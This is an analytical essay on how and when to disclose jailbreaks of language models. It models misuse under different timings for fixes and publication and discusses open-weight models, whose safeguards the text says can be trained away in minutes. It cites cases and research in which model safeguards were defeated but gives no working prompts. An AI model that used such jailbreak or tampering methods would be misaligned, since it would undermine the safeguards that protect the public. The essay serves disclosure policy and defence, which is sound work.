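*Securing AI*, a 2022 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that reports of machine-learning flaws focus more on informing users and less on vendors. That advice suits a company that has adapted a model for its own purposes, but ordinary chatbot users can do little with a jailbreak report. The people who can act on one are mostly other developers, businesses and officials.

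Other developers can try the jailbreak on their own models and retrain their classifiers. They need the method, but they can get it privately.

A business that builds a product on the model can add its own filter, limit what the model can access, or change provider. The security bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) estimated that a universal jailbreak like the one for GPT-5.5 affects "hundreds of millions" of people and companies that reach the model through other products. It asked what a disclosure period should look like when it covers "every API consumer" (everyone whose software calls the model).

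The waiting period before disclosure need not be long for the sake of businesses that use the model, because the provider's fix reaches all of them at once. Most of them are not victims of the jailbreak either. A business mainly needs to know that it can't rely on the provider's safeguards alone, and for that it needs the date, the model, the subject area and whether the jailbreak still works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that policymakers and the public should learn that jailbreaks exist once it is safe to tell them. Officials can use this information to decide whether voluntary testing is enough or whether a company is slow to fix serious problems.

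How much these readers gain depends on what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warning defenders is redundant if they are already aware of the problem. Everyone in the field knows that models can be jailbroken, so a bare announcement of another jailbreak is nearly worthless. Readers would learn something new from an announcement that a particular model gave detailed help with computer attacks for 40 days after the jailbreak was privately reported.

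CSET also recommended prioritizing working exploits, because defenders often can't tell whether a machine-learning system is vulnerable without attacking it. Likewise, a business with its own filter has to try the jailbreak to find out whether the filter stops it. But the prompt doesn't have to be public for this, because the business could get it under an agreement or a coordinator could run the test.

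Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, already sells that kind of access. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones, and advertises "hundreds of days" of early access for paying customers. Businesses that can use the information get it early, but only if they pay, and each new customer could leak it.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a more open way of choosing recipients. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to labels. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to all reports relevant to cybersecurity. For jailbreaks, the centre could send subscribers an outline and give the prompt only to the developers who have to fix the vulnerability.

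### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the quality of a fix and the timing of publication interact. Suppose a jailbreak leads to one case of misuse a day while few people know about it, and publishing the method multiplies misuse by 20. A fix stops most of the misuse but leaves a share, s. The calculation covers the 180 days after the private report.

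Take a provider that fixes the jailbreak on day 14 and a finder who publishes the method on day 30, with s = 0.01:

- For 14 days the jailbreak is secret and unfixed, which gives 14 cases.
- For the next 16 days it is secret and fixed, which gives 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 cases.
- For the last 150 days it is public and fixed, which gives 150 × 20 × 0.01 = 30 cases.

The total is about 44. If the finder instead publishes at once, which forces a fix within three days, there are 3 × 20 = 60 cases before the fix and 177 × 20 × 0.01 = 35 after it, for a total of about 95.

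| What happens | Cases if s = 0.01 | Cases if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider fixes on day 14, finder publishes the method on day 30 | 44 | 919 |
| Finder publishes the method at once, provider fixes on day 3 | 95 | 1,122 |
| Provider fixes on day 14, finder never publishes the method | 16 | 64 |
| Provider ignores the report, finder stays silent | 180 | 180 |
| Provider ignores the report, finder publishes the method on day 45, provider fixes on day 48 | 131 | 897 |

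In both columns, waiting for the fix before publishing leads to less misuse than publishing at once. The reduction is more than half with a good fix but only 18% with a leaky one, where 900 of the 919 cases come after publication. When variants keep working after the fix, the order of fix and publication matters much less than whether the finder publishes the method at all.

After a fix, a published jailbreak causes 20 × s cases of misuse a day, compared with one a day when it was secret and unfixed. If s is above 5%, publishing the method after the fix leaves more misuse each day than there was before the fix.

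Real classifiers may fall on either side of that line. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, about 0.4% of attacks using known strategies still worked against the retrained classifier, compared with about 6.4% of attacks using unseen variants. By this measure, publishing would be tolerable if attackers only copied the jailbreak but harmful if they adapted it.

### What follows for deadlines and for withholding methods

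If a provider ignores private reports, staying silent is a poor policy for the finder. With a good fix, publishing on day 45 reduces the total from 180 cases to about 131. A shorter deadline reduces it further, because each day of waiting adds about 0.8 cases. Publishing on day 14 would reduce the total to about 107.

But the threat to publish the method works well only if the resulting fix is good. With s = 0.3, publishing on day 45 leads to 897 cases, almost five times as many as staying silent does. The two policies lead to the same number of cases when s is just under 0.03, and the finder can't know s before the provider has built the fix. Carrying out the threat may hurt the public far more than it hurts the company.

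Publishing only the jailbreak's existence is a safer way to apply pressure. Suppose the finder publishes a notice naming the provider on day 45, the notice reveals too little to increase misuse, and the provider produces a fix 14 days later. The total is then about 60 cases with s = 0.01 and 95 with s = 0.3. Both totals are lower than under silence and much lower than if the finder published the method. Even if the notice doubled misuse, the total with s = 0.3 would be about 146.

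This depends on the provider caring about the notice. If the provider does nothing and the notice doubles misuse, the total rises to 315. Nobody knows how strongly such notices affect AI companies. A finder could make a notice more effective by repeating the test every few weeks and publishing whether the jailbreak still works.

It is therefore better to announce that a jailbreak exists on one date and publish the method on another. The announcement can have a fixed deadline of 30 or 45 days, as in software. The method should wait until someone other than the provider has tested the fix against variants of the jailbreak, however long that takes.

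A long private repair can still be better than immediate publication. If s = 0.01 and the method becomes public 16 days after the fix, private repair is the better choice as long as it takes no more than 78 days. A provider's need for three weeks to train and test a classifier is therefore not a reason to publish early.

Even with a good fix, publishing the method adds about 28 cases to the 16 that would have happened anyway. Those extra cases might be acceptable if the research improves later safeguards. With a leaky fix, publishing adds about 855 cases, which is much harder to justify.

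### What the calculation leaves out

The factor of 20 is a guess. The increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured for software varied enormously, and those for jailbreaks may too. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Nearly everyone is skilled enough to use a jailbreak that only requires pasting in a single prompt, so the factor for such a jailbreak could be large.

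For a jailbreak that people already share on public forums, the factor could be close to one. If it is below about 4, and s = 0.01, publishing at once produces less misuse than waiting, because it shortens the time to a fix from 14 days to three. The Time Bandit case suggests that this estimate of publicity's effect is optimistic.

Rediscovery weakens the case for waiting, though perhaps less than one might expect. If someone else posts the method on day 7 and the provider fixes it three days later, the total with s = 0.01 is about 101, slightly worse than if the first finder had published immediately. Waiting is then the worse choice only if the chance of such a leak is above about 90%.

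Attackers who quietly rediscover the jailbreak are a bigger problem. If they already cause five cases of misuse a day, and misuse after publication would still be 20 cases a day, waiting leads to about 101 cases and publishing at once leads to about 95. The two policies are nearly equal, which supports a short embargo for any jailbreak the provider finds in its own records.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of awareness. Other developers may repair their models after reading a report, and businesses may add filters. But awareness would have to prevent 95% of the misuse that followed to offset a 20-fold increase. A public outline and private notices would provide most of that awareness without the increase.

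The calculation probably also overstates the totals for leaky fixes, because it holds the factor of 20 and s constant for five months. In practice, people lose interest in old prompts and providers keep retraining their classifiers. Attackers who lose one jailbreak may also switch to another, which would make the policies differ less than the table suggests. The calculation also counts every case equally, but a single set of usable weapon instructions could matter more than hundreds of minor abuses. For jailbreaks that produce such instructions, even s = 0.01 may be too high to justify publication.

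### Open-weight models

When someone jailbreaks an open-weight model, the copies people have already downloaded can't be fixed, so s is 1 for those copies. In the calculation, publishing at once gives 3,600 cases, publishing on day 30 gives 3,030, and never publishing gives 180. The embargo prevents 570 cases by postponing the increase, but the copies stay unfixed in the meantime.

Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the developer can't guarantee that they will adopt an updated version.

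The factor of 20 is probably much too high here, because attackers have an easier option than jailbreaking, which is to train the safeguards out of a downloaded model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, attackers can undo even training designed to resist such tampering in minutes, with a few dozen examples. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reported that researchers there and at FAR.AI had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. A published prompt adds little for someone who can do this. It matters more to people who lack the skill or the hardware and use the model through a website.

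That website is also the main place where waiting to disclose still helps, because its operator can put a classifier in front of the model, as OpenAI or Anthropic would. But dozens of companies may host the same model, and each has to act separately, so there is again a delay between a fix and its installation. A finder should therefore notify the large hosting companies as well as the developer.

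Delaying disclosure of an open model's jailbreak can also protect closed models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reviews research in which attacks developed with full access to one model also worked on others, sometimes unrelated ones. If the jailbreak also works on a closed model, an embargo gives that model's provider time to respond, even though copies of the open model stay vulnerable.

Future releases also benefit. A developer can slow the spread of the weak version by replacing the download with a safer one. It can also remove dangerous material from the data used to train the next model. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that this was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. A jailbreak can't easily extract knowledge that the model never learned, but removing the data requires building a new model, which takes far longer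 than any normal embargo.

For open-weight models, private reporting and repair should therefore happen mostly before release. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Shevlane and Dafoe recount. Two master's students at Brown University soon published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

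In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2, and announced a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in them, according to Dataconomy. Pliny posted on X on 6 August that he had jailbroken them. Reporting the jailbreak privately first would have given hosting companies some time to add filters, but it could not have fixed the downloaded copies. The same prize would have improved safety more if OpenAI had run the challenge before the release.

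### How researchers published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one practice. *Sockpuppetting* (January 2026), a paper on jailbreaking open-weight models, describes its techniques in full and gives two reasons for doing so. First, skilled attackers can already choose from many documented methods, so the paper mostly helps people with limited resources and knowledge. Second, open-weight models are hard to defend against this kind of attack because any defence has to be inside the model itself.

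The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a clear, easy recipe helps people with limited skill the most. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the general argument that a publication adds little to what is already available. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow, because many small additions can together make misuse much easier. This standard seems right for a new and simpler recipe, but too strict for a method anyone can already copy.

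The second reason supports sharing the techniques with people who design defences. *Sockpuppetting* points out that nobody had published a thorough test of existing defences against such attacks. The same reason is a weaker argument for sharing the techniques with everyone, because the lack of a good defence also makes publication dangerous.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) followed the software sequence more closely. Its researchers contacted the affected providers and split their material into two sets. The public set has cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results, but leaves out the details most useful to an attacker. Providers and confidential reviewers can get the full transcripts.

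The researchers also offer a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would change if the restricted files did. An auditor can use it later to confirm that everyone received the same evidence. This would be useful for jailbreak reports generally, because a finder could publish the fingerprint on the day of the private report and prove months later what the provider had received, without publishing the prompt.

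Mozilla's 0DIN programme has used long delays. It published a jailbreak of GPT-4o, Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3 on 14 November, 240 days after the disclosure date it lists (0DIN, 2025). That gave OpenAI ample time to fix GPT-4o. But DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model, so copies downloaded before any fix were as vulnerable in November as in March.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends against making full disclosure the default, especially for attacks on open-weight models. It would still let researchers publish total scores, measures of uncertainty and cleaned-up examples. Publishing that much is a reasonable minimum whether or not a model's weights are open.

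Open-weight models also limit how long a jailbreak of a hosted model is worth keeping secret. *Policy Pulse* reported a CAISI finding from spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading closed models in hacking skill. Once attackers can download a model that does the same work and remove its safeguards, they no longer need a jailbreak of the older hosted model, and publishing the method does less harm. This doesn't apply if the method also works on the provider's newer, more capable models, so someone would have to test it on those before publishing.
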